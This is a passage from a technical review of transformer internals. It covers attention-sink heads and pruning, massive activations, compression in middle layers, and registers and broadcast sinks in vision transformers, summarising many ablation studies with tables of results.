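On MMLU, the best score other than first-token weight identified between 5.8% and 20.6% of heads as inactive, depending on the model. First-token weight did slightly better than all the alternatives in three of the 14 models. It did very badly in the OLMo-2 models, identifying between 0.4% and 2.1% of heads as inactive where another score identified between 8% and 21%.

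The claim that counting first-token sinks misses more than 7% of heads is based on a difference of 7.56 percentage points on MMLU. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets one score against the best of eleven others, picked separately for each model on the same questions used to measure accuracy. But this selection can't account for the whole gap. Relative output length was the best score in eight models, and it classified 7.29% of heads as inactive in a ninth. Even if it had classified none as inactive in the other five, its average over the 14 models would be 8.8%, nearly twice the figure for first-token weight.

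It makes sense that output length worked best, since a head affects the model only through its output. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues got similar results whether they measured the output before or after its projection into the residual stream. In three models, the average share of removable heads was 8.60% with one measure and 8.29% with the other.

First-token weight also fails because the sink may be at another token. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and the OLMo-2 models often divide their attention between the first token and a later one. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold for first-token weight to 7.7% to flag 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU, far below the usual 30% standard for a first-token sink. Fu and colleagues add that punctuation can serve as a local sink, which a measure based on a single token will miss.

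Some of the missing 7% may therefore be ordinary no-op heads with a sink in an unexpected place. The study doesn't count these separately from heads that write little for other reasons, such as having short value vectors throughout.

The two approaches also tend to pick different heads. On web text in Llama-3.1-8B, with each score set to flag about 10% of heads, first-token weight flagged fewer than a fifth of the heads that any other score did, except for its own relative version. The difference between 12.18% and 4.61% therefore probably understates how many heads first-token weight misses. Zeroing both sets of heads together might also push the total above 12%, unless the model can do without either set but not both.

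### What the 12% depends on

A head classed as inactive can still have a sizable output. With relative output length, the threshold that flagged 15% of heads on MMLU in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was 0.457, so a flagged head's output could be nearly half as long as the average in its layer. The model could do without these heads on MMLU, but many of them were probably not performing a no-op. Some may have written information that the questions didn't require or that other heads also supplied.

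Fine-tuning gives another reason not to treat the share of removable heads as the share that are inactive. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning a trained model, for example to follow instructions, hardly changed the distribution of head scores. Yet in OLMo-2-7B, the removable share on MMLU rose from 8.3% to 19.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning. The heads behaved much as before, so the rise mainly reflects a change in how much removal the model's accuracy could withstand. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share instead fell from 17.1% in the base model to 11.0% in the instruction-tuned one.

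Results for single models can also be erratic. Judged by first-token weight on PIQA, no heads were removable in Llama-3.1-8B, but 31.3% were in its instruction-tuned version. The averages are more reliable than the individual entries, though they still depend on the 1% tolerance. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so one percentage point is about 140 answers. Accuracy reflects only the net change, so a model could get several hundred questions newly wrong and nearly as many newly right and still be within the tolerance.

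Choosing heads afresh for each prompt also gives a more favourable result than permanent pruning would. A developer couldn't delete 12% of the heads in these models and expect the same accuracy, because a head that is inactive on one question may be needed for the next. The method doesn't save computation as it stands, because the best score requires the head's output, which the model therefore has to compute before it can be discarded.

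The share of heads flagged as inactive also depends on text length. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tracked this share on three texts as they grew longer, using OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and fixed thresholds. The share flagged by first-token weight kept falling, since each token had more others to attend to. The share flagged by relative output length fluctuated at first and then settled.

The test is stricter in one respect than removing heads one at a time, because it zeroes all the flagged heads together and they can't compensate for one another. But the remaining heads can still compensate, and this self-repair may lead the test to understate what the zeroed heads normally do.

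Multiple-choice exams are also a lenient test of disabling heads, because the model reads the prompt once and the evaluation only compares the probabilities it gives to the answers. When a model writes a long answer, each token becomes input for the next, so disabling the wrong head can spoil everything that follows. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mention this risk but didn't test generation.

### Permanently removing first-token sink heads

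*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom et al., 2026) ranked heads by their average attention to BOS on MMLU questions and permanently zeroed the highest-ranked ones. It left the first and last layers alone and did no retraining.

Before that, they removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing heads with high BOS scores consistently left MMLU accuracy close to its original level. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, especially in Gemma-3-4B. That model has only 272 heads, while the other two each have more than 1,000, and Sok and colleagues suggest that this makes each of its heads harder to replace.

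The next table shows the effect of removing 12.5% of heads together. The multiple-choice column averages eight benchmarks, including MMLU. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and lower is better.

| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 49.1% → 44.5% | 7.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% | 17.3 → 19.9 |

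Removing these heads does little harm to multiple-choice scores but can greatly reduce performance on other tests. Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems, where the model has to write out its solutions, and its score on a programming benchmark fell from 75.0% to 54.3%. Removing 25% of heads from Llama-3.1-8B raised its perplexity to 20.6, while its multiple-choice average was still 63.1%.

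The losses on GSM8K have two likely causes, and both may apply. Small errors can accumulate over a long solution. The heads were also ranked on MMLU, so those pruned may include some that, like the one in Llama 2 7B, attend to the first token on one kind of text but are useful on another. Ranking the heads on mathematics problems and pruning again would help tell these explanations apart.

Sok and colleagues found that attention to BOS was nevertheless a better guide than two standard pruning criteria, one based on the size of the weights and one that also considers activations. In Qwen3-4B, pruning by these criteria left GSM8K accuracy at 1.7% and 18.8%, respectively. The order sometimes changed for predicting ordinary text, and in Llama-3.1-8B the activation-based criterion raised perplexity only to 8.5.

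The head experiments lack a comparison with random heads from the same layers. High BOS scores are concentrated in the deeper layers, which earlier work had found easier to prune, so the ranking may work partly because it selects deep heads. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, removing heads from the early layers also had little effect, even though their BOS scores were low. In Llama-3.1-8B, some early layers had elevated BOS scores, and removing their heads occasionally lowered accuracy.

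*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing some heads with high sink scores improved performance, while removing others with similar scores harmed it, in models that handle several kinds of input, such as sound and video. This is good evidence that a head with a high sink score isn't necessarily redundant. The paper also suggests that the sinks' value vectors carry useful information. Removing whole heads can't show that, because it also removes whatever the heads copy from other tokens. Zeroing only the sinks' value vectors would test this.

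### Influential sink heads early in training

One finding seems to contradict the idea that sink heads matter little. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated which heads are responsible when a model suddenly learns to complete a repeated string or a numbered list. They studied models with 14 to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training).

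For a given text, they found the earliest checkpoint that predicted the right next token and the checkpoint just before it. They then inserted one head's attention map from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, keeping the earlier checkpoint's value vectors. They counted the heads that most changed the probability of the right token as causal. Many of the top heads were sinks, especially at early checkpoints.

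Baherwani and colleagues were looking for interpretable patterns, so they discarded any head whose weight on the first token rose between the two checkpoints for every token in the text. They don't report how many heads this removed or how large the effects were, so the observation is suggestive at best.

It is also compatible with the pruning results, because inserting a sink pattern is nearly the opposite of removing a sink head. Suppose the three-token head from the start of this report spreads its attention evenly at the earlier checkpoint. With the same value vectors, its output is about (1.01, 1.33). Inserting the later weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 shrinks the output to (0.20, 0.16), a change of 1.43. Zeroing the head once it has become a sink changes the output by only 0.25. Turning a head into a sink can therefore have a much larger effect than removing it afterwards. If the head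 had been adding noise, turning it into a sink could even make the right answer more likely.

Attention sinks may also contribute more to a head's output early in training than they do later. Guo and colleagues found that in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly near the start of training, but the sinks' value vectors became much shorter only between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Before the vectors shrank, a head could attend mostly to a sink and still copy a sizeable vector from it.

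Guo and colleagues attribute the delay to a feedback loop. If the sink's value vector is short, a head can reduce unwanted output by attending more to the sink. If the head already attends heavily to the sink, anything left in that vector affects many tokens, so training shrinks it further. In a simplified version of their character task, they proved that once the value vector is small and constant, the sink's score grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. In the small transformer, both trends continued long after the model had almost mastered the task.

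The evidence from OLMo comes from one layer and one short text, and Pythia is a different family of much smaller models. Nobody has shown that the sinks in Baherwani and colleagues' early checkpoints had long value vectors. Zeroing the same heads at early and late checkpoints would directly test whether they lose their importance.

Michel and colleagues pruned heads from a small German-to-English translation model after successive passes through its training data. In the first two passes, quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, which suggests that most heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original BLEU score. In that model, at least, heads became dispensable during training, so a count taken at the end would have been wrong for the first passes.

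## Massive activations

The first token in a language model often receives a large share of the attention and has an extreme vector in the residual stream. A few of the vector's entries can be thousands of times larger than a typical entry, and their values hardly change from one text to another. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these entries massive activations and found that Llama 2 7B's performance collapses when four of them are removed.

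### Size and location

The table gives the largest entries after one middle layer of each model, ignoring their signs.

| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 0.3 |

Sun and colleagues call an entry massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. When Llama 2 7B processes a short text, at most four of roughly 40,000 entries qualify. In Llama 2 70B, some exceed 15,000.

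Massive activations occur in the same few dimensions for every text. Llama 2 7B has them in dimensions 1415 and 2533 out of 4,096, on the first token and on the first full stop or newline. They appear abruptly in layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. In Llama 2 13B only the first token has them, while Mixtral also has them on words such as "and" and "of".

Language models also have outlier features, which are dimensions with large values on many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of them contained a massive activation.

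### Zero and mean replacement

To test whether the entries matter, Sun and colleagues changed them in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. They set the entries either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts from another dataset. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
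|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The model depends on the values of these massive activations but does not use their small variations from one text to another. They act as a constant, like the vector that the head described earlier adds to every text.

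This conclusion applies to the values of the massive activations, not their positions. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations occur on the first full stop, whose position depends on the text, and replacing their values with the mean values leaves them on that token.

As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of entries close to the median, which did no harm. The control matches the number of entries but not the size of the change, since zeroing an entry of 0.2 is a much smaller intervention than zeroing one of 2,600. No other entries are large enough for a closer match.

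Layer normalisation helps to explain why zeroing does so much damage. Apart from some learned weights, each attention or feed-forward layer in a Llama model reads a token's vector x as

√d · x / ‖x‖

where d is the number of entries and ‖x‖ is the vector's length. Suppose two of 4,096 entries are 2,557 and −1,507, their averages in Llama 2 7B, and all the others have a size of 0.2. The vector's length is about 2,968. Normalisation turns the massive entries into about 55 and −32, and the others into about 0.004. With the massive entries set to zero, the length is only 12.8, and the others become 1.0, more than 200 times as large as before.

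Zeroing two entries therefore changes the whole vector that the next layer receives. Some of the damage is probably due to what Li and Janson call spoofing, which replacing the entries with their means avoids. Each entry's standard deviation is about 5.5% of its mean, and if the two rise and fall together, normalisation also cancels most of that variation.

### A constant term in attention

Since normalisation makes tokens with massive activations look almost identical to the next layer, their keys and values are nearly constant too. Attention concentrates on these tokens from the following layer onwards. Sun and colleagues split an attention head's output at token k into two sums:

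output at k = Σ_{i in C} αₖᵢ vᵢ + Σ_{i not in C} αₖᵢ vᵢ

Here C is the set of tokens with massive activations, αₖᵢ is the attention weight from token k to token i, and vᵢ is a value vector. For "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in Llama 2 7B, C contains "Summer" and the first full stop. When plotted, the first sum looked nearly the same for different tokens k and across several texts, so it acts as a bias, a fixed vector that the layer adds regardless of the input. This is compatible with the sink's role as a volume control, because a constant term can also be small.

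If models create massive activations to obtain such a bias, they shouldn't need them when the architecture supplies one. Sun and colleagues gave each head in GPT-2 a learned key k′ and value v′, which act like an extra token:

softmax(Q[Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′]

Sun and colleagues trained the model with explicit biases, an ordinary GPT-2, and a GPT-2 with a learned sink token at the start of every text, each on about 2 billion tokens. All three scored 3.04 on held-out text. Sun and colleagues call this score perplexity, but it is more likely the loss. Massive activations disappeared only in the model with explicit biases, where most of the attention went to the extra key.

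Three other changes did not remove the massive activations. One fixed the extra key and value at zero, another added a learned dimension to the queries and keys, and the last added a learned vector directly to the attention output. The failure of the last suggests that the model needs a learned key that can receive attention, as well as a constant in its output.

### Models that tolerate zeroing

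The collapse of two Llama models did not generalize well to other models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the interventions on a much wider range of models, with BOS before each text. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for most of these models.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
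| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

Zeroing the massive activations in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B changed perplexity by less than 1%. Replacing them with their mean did almost no harm in any model. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations.

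Neither size nor model family predicts whether a model tolerates zeroing its massive activations. Gemma 3 tolerates it at 1 and 12 billion parameters but not at 4 billion. Owen and colleagues found only a weak tendency for zeroing to do more harm when the massive activations rise sharply in the first few layers, stay level and then fall sharply near the end.

This tendency may partly reflect the test, which zeroed the entries only in the layer where massive activations first appear. In Phi-2 and OPT the large values build up gradually, and in Falcon 2 11B they rise in several steps, so later layers could add much of the constant after the intervention. Zeroing the same entries in every layer would help distinguish models that work without massive activations from models whose later layers restore them.

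Explicit biases also generalize less well than the GPT-2 experiment suggested. Owen and colleagues tested them in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model and concluded that how well they work depends on the architecture. They worked better when combined with a method that rescales the weights during training.

Even where massive activations matter little, a model may depend on a constant component spread over many dimensions. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) found that replacing the dimensions that contain massive activations with constants at layer 16 of Phi-2 raised the prediction loss by 0.086, while removing the average direction of the residual stream there raised it by 0.493. Tuomi attributes the larger increase to feed-forward units that this direction normally keeps switched off. In layer 10, removing it made about nine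 times as many units strongly active. The loss figures come from only 16 sentences.

Harm can be measured by perplexity or, as in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), by how often predictions stay the same when an attacker alters the input. Zeroing massive activations made predictions less stable in Pythia-160M, a GPT model and a small image transformer, while zeroing the same number of random entries had little effect. But zeroing some activations also greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs, so the instability may be part of general damage to the model.

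### The layer where they begin

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) traced massive activations to one layer in each model studied: layer 2 in Mistral 7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) examined attention and feed-forward layers separately and reached nearly the same conclusion. It also identified the feed-forward part of layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, but found contributions from both layers 4 and 5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

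For a token with normalised vector h, the output of such a feed-forward layer in a massive dimension k is approximately

λₖ (s · h)²

where λₖ is an unusually large number and s is a direction that the massive dimensions share. A token aligned with s therefore gets very large values in all of these dimensions at once, in proportions set by the λₖ. For most tokens s · h is near zero, and squaring makes it smaller still.

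The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This steers almost any first token towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines attend heavily to themselves in early layers and can move towards s in a similar way. One or a few layers near the end of the network cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size but opposite sign.

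Shi and colleagues then weakened the resulting attention sink in Qwen3-4B. In every later layer, they zeroed the dimensions of the first token's attention input that had the largest learned weights in layer normalisation. They did this either only when testing a fine-tuned model or during fine-tuning as well. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 64.4.

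| Dimensions masked | Only at test time | During fine-tuning too |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 30% | 64.9 | 64.7 |
| 50% | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| 70% | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| 100% | 37.9 | 62.2 |

Weakening the sink slightly improved the average, while completely removing it from a model trained with it ruined the model. But when the model could adapt during fine-tuning, complete removal lowered the score by only about two points. Much of the damage at test time therefore comes from removing the sink suddenly, not from a lasting need for the first token's vector.

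The improvement from partial masking is small and does not occur in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking at test time slightly lowered all five scores. The method may also leave the massive activations largely unmasked. When Shi and colleagues masked the largest entries instead, accuracy on PIQA fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is about chance. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that dimensions prone to outliers usually have very small normalisation weights. If this is also true of Qwen3-4B, choosing dimensions with large weights would mostly avoid the massive activations.

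### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens, but a model can have one without the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, varying only the normalisation.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before each attention or feed-forward layer | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
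| Before and after each one | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each one, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replaced by a tanh function on each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The third design reduced the largest entry about fortyfold with little effect on sinks or perplexity. With ordinary normalisation, massive activations are a convenient way to give the first token a constant key that attracts attention. The other designs produced sinks by other means. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore attribute the overlap between massive activations and sinks to the architecture.

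Qiu and colleagues argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers have a more essential role, because a model uses them to rescale the other entries in a vector. In the normalisation example above, two massive entries reduced the others from 1.0 to 0.004. When the researchers capped residual-stream entries at 1,000 while training a 2-billion-parameter model, its final loss was 1.970, compared with 1.964 without the cap. With a cap of 100 or 10, training diverged.

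A cap can disrupt training for reasons other than lost rescaling, because entries held at the limit usually pass back no gradient. The experiments with gates are more informative. With gated attention, the model could train with a cap of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003. A further set of gates after each normalisation step reduced the largest entry from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. These results support the rescaling account and show that a model can rescale its vectors without such large entries. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why rescaling helps.

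They also distinguish massive activations from residual sinks, their term for dimensions that stay large on most tokens. GPT-OSS has no massive activations. Its persistent large values, mentioned earlier, are residual sinks, so they don't count against the idea that massive activations help to form attention sinks.

The two groups got different results when they replaced normalisation with tanh. Qiu and colleagues' tanh model diverged at every learning rate they tried above 0.0005, and even at 0.0005 its loss was 0.259 higher than their ordinary model's. Sun, Canziani and colleagues' tanh model did as well as their ordinary one. The difference may be due to learning rate, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003, while Qiu and colleagues trained their ordinary model at 0.0043. If so, rescaling matters most at high learning rates.

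In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer. Vemula gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for the answer. The models developed massive activations in that channel too, again on the first token and in fixed dimensions, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the activations larger. Vemula takes this as evidence that massive activations have a function. The result at least counts against lack of separate space as the cause, but the design did not give the models another way to form a sink or rescale their vectors.

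### How they form in training

Chance largely determines which dimensions become massive. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting points. The three dimensions with the largest activations on the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, those three dimensions were already the largest by about training step 4,000 of 143,000.

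Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the three dimensions' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. The three are partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of them reduced attention to the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Removing random dimensions had a negligible effect.

McClendon and colleagues also examined weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights during training. They resumed training a 51-million-parameter model near the point where activations peaked. Typical activations kept growing without weight decay but shrank with it. The massive activation's peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so a fourfold increase in λ roughly halves the peak. Consistent with this, the largest entry in the 7-billion-parameter models of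 Sun, Canziani and colleagues reached 12,275 without weight decay, compared with 3,818 with it, though fewer heads had sinks and perplexity was slightly worse without it.

Large vectors may also help to stabilise training. A token that many others attend to receives gradients from all of them. Layer normalisation divides those gradients by the root mean square of the token's vector, so a longer vector weakens them. When McClendon and colleagues removed large dimensions one at a time, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the root mean square, as this account predicts. Removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so in this small model the benefit came from the vector's total length rather than its largest entry. A test that zeroes entries in a finished model cannot detect this effect, because the model is no longer learning.

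### Compressed middle layers

Massive activations also affect measurements of a model's representations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines how they distort the ranking of features. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) links them to the apparent compression of information in middle layers, where most of the variation among token vectors lies along very few directions.

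They prove that a sufficiently large massive activation must cause this compression. A simplified version of the argument uses the token vectors as the rows of a matrix. The share of the total squared length that lies along the matrix's main direction is at least

‖x₁‖² / Σ ‖xᵢ‖²

where x₁ is the first token's vector and the sum includes every token. If x₁ has the length of 2,968 from the earlier example and 99 other tokens have lengths of about 12.8, this share is at least 99.8%.

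The bound holds for any directions of the other 99 vectors, so a measure that includes the first token can indicate extreme compression even if the other tokens' vectors remain varied. Measuring those tokens separately would show how much of the compression affects the text itself.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that compression and attention sinks emerged together when the BOS token developed massive activations, in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Their ablation results were consistent with their theory. They propose that models mix information broadly in early layers, work on compressed representations with little mixing in the middle layers, and refine those representations selectively near the end. The ablations support the link between massive activations and compression more directly than they support this account of what each stage is for.

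## High-attention tokens in image models

A vision transformer's tokens are patches of an image, often plus a CLS token like BERT's, whose final vector represents the whole image. No mask hides later tokens, so a heavily attended patch, unlike the first token of a left-to-right language model, can collect information about the whole image and pass it on. It can also serve as a no-op, and the two uses look the same in an attention map.

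### Outlier patches and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels. In a 40-layer version, the final vectors of most patches had lengths below 100, but 2.37% had lengths above 150. These outliers were usually in plain background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They appeared around layer 15, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

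Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patch vectors to find out what information the outliers contained. The classifiers predicted a patch's position in the image correctly for 41.7% of ordinary patches but only 22.8% of outliers. The outliers were much more useful for identifying the content of the whole image. On a dataset of car photographs, classifiers identified the type of car correctly 85.2% of the time from one outlier, compared with 10.8% from one ordinary patch.

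Darcet and colleagues inferred that large models reuse redundant patches to store and process global information. To give the models a better place for this, they added registers, which are extra learned tokens that join the input and that the model discards at the end. Three kinds of image model trained with registers no longer had outlier patches, and most benchmark scores stayed level or rose slightly. The largest gains were in locating objects without labels, where DINOv2's success rate on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. The rate fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

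These experiments show that the outliers contain global information, but they don't show that the model uses it. A patch that attends to the whole image might hold a summary of it that no later layer uses.

### Moving the outliers without retraining

Registers can be added after training. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced OpenCLIP's outliers to a few feed-forward units that were strongly active on every outlier patch. They added a blank token to the input, copied each unit's highest activation to that token and set the unit to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the blank token. Doing the same with random units had little effect, even with equally large activations.

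In DINOv2, the blank token raised the success rate at locating objects from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% achieved by a model trained with registers. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, stayed at 71.3%.

When Jiang and colleagues zeroed the units without moving their activity elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head an extra key and value, fixed at the blank token's averages over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, even though no outliers remained in the model.

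Massive activations in Llama 2 showed the same pattern, where setting them to zero ruined performance but replacing them with their mean did no harm. To classify photographs, OpenCLIP needs only a constant from its outliers, not any information they hold about the particular image. This is evidence against the idea that the outliers act as working memory, at least for this task. However, the evidence that outliers store information comes mainly from DINOv2, and the two models may differ.

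Outliers displace the content of the patches they occupy. A word written on an object can lead CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, to misclassify the image. Such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but when Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches containing the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image (7.6%).

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) took a version of DINOv2 trained with four registers and replaced them with average values, one after another. The model tolerated the loss of about one register. When more were replaced, signals resembling the old outliers reappeared in its attention maps. The paper concludes that registers stabilise the model in the same way for every image. But if each register was replaced with its own average over many images, the replacement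 would have preserved any constant that the register supplied. The model's failure after further replacements would then suggest that some of the registers' variation between images matters.

### No-op and broadcast sinks

Fesser and colleagues set out to distinguish the two uses of a heavily attended token, or sink. In a no-op, the sink's value vector is close to zero. In a broadcast, the value vector has an ordinary length, and the head adds it to every token that attends to the sink.

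Each mechanism has a measurable effect outside the attention map. For the no-op, the sink has a short value vector, as the earlier bound requires. For example, if the sink receives 95% of the attention, the output is no longer than 0.1, and no value vector is longer than 8, then the sink's value vector can be no longer than 0.53.

For a broadcast, the prediction concerns all the tokens' updates together. With the updates as the rows of a matrix O, a for the column of attention weights on the sink, and v for the sink's value vector,

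O ≈ a vᵀ

A matrix of this form has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same vector. For example, if three tokens give a sink attention weights of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.99 and the sink's value vector is (2, 1), their updates are about (1.90, 0.95), (1.80, 0.90) and (1.98, 0.99). If every token gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, ignoring the other tokens changes each row by at most ε times the length of the longest value vector.

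Adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so a shared update does not necessarily make them more alike. Broadcasting therefore differs from the over-mixing that Barbero and colleagues worry about in language models, although both spread information widely.

### A toy task that needs a broadcast

The earlier no-op task taught a one-head network to leave some tokens unchanged. For the broadcast task, Fesser and colleagues gave 32 random vectors to a network with two attention layers. The network had to find the vector that pointed furthest in a fixed direction, rotate it, and add the result to every token. The two layers learned to give the correct source token an average of 93% and 97% of their attention.

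They then altered one layer at a time. The last column shows how far the output is from what would have been correct if the source had come from another input, so a low number means that the other input's content reached the output.

| Intervention | Layer | Error on the task | Error against the other input's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Zero the source's value | First | 4.365 | 6.885 |
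| Zero the source's value | Second | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| Insert another input's source value | First | 0.102 | 1.868 |
| Insert another input's source value | Second | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| Insert another input's ordinary value | Second | 2.013 | 2.123 |
| Zero an ordinary token's value | Second | 0.049 | 1.915 |

The second layer carries content specific to each input. Replacing its source value with another input's transferred that input's content almost completely. The same swap in the first layer hardly changed the answer, so the first layer's sink supplies something the network depends on but that is much the same for every input. Zeroing alone makes the first layer's sink look like the more important of the two.

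### Both mechanisms in DINOv2

In a large DINOv2 model, Fesser and colleagues measured the length of each sink's value vector relative to the others in its head, and how close the head's updates came to rank one. The sinks formed two clusters. In the early and middle layers, many had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as no-ops require. In deeper layers, some sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and their heads' updates were approximately rank one. In this model and two others, the sinks also shifted from CLS to image patches with depth.

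They then intervened on sinks of both kinds and measured the change in the patches' final vectors.

| Intervention | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little change | Much smaller change than an ordinary value causes |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little change | Much smaller change than an ordinary value causes |
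| Insert an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

Removing attention disrupts both kinds, so it cannot tell them apart. Zeroing the value can.

The swaps between images showed that what these sinks "broadcast" is largely the same for every image. The sinks resemble the first layer's sink in the toy task, which the network needed even though it did not carry the message. A fixed key and value also restored OpenCLIP's accuracy, which is consistent with this finding. Fesser and colleagues measured changes in the model's vectors, not its performance on a task. They also tested only some heads, and others may well pass on information about the image.

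Registers take over both roles. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, they absorbed most of the attention that had gone to CLS and patch sinks, so registers clean up the patches without removing the sinks. Most of the resulting sinks had very short value vectors, while a smaller group had value vectors of ordinary length and produced rank-one updates.

Registers also have different roles in an image generator that operates directly on pixels. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify an image's class from single registers. Accuracy was about 0.9 for some registers, about 0.4 for others and about 0.02 for those with the longest vectors. In DINOv2, by contrast, the patches with the longest vectors contained the most information about the whole image. The length of a token's vector is therefore no better a guide to what the token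 contains than its share of attention.

### Gates remove one kind and add the other

If no-op sinks exist because they let heads output almost nothing, gates should make them unnecessary, as they do in language models. Broadcast sinks would need a different substitute, so Fesser and colleagues had each layer pool all tokens into a single vector and add it back to each token through a gate. This vector has no position in the sequence, so tokens cannot attend to it.

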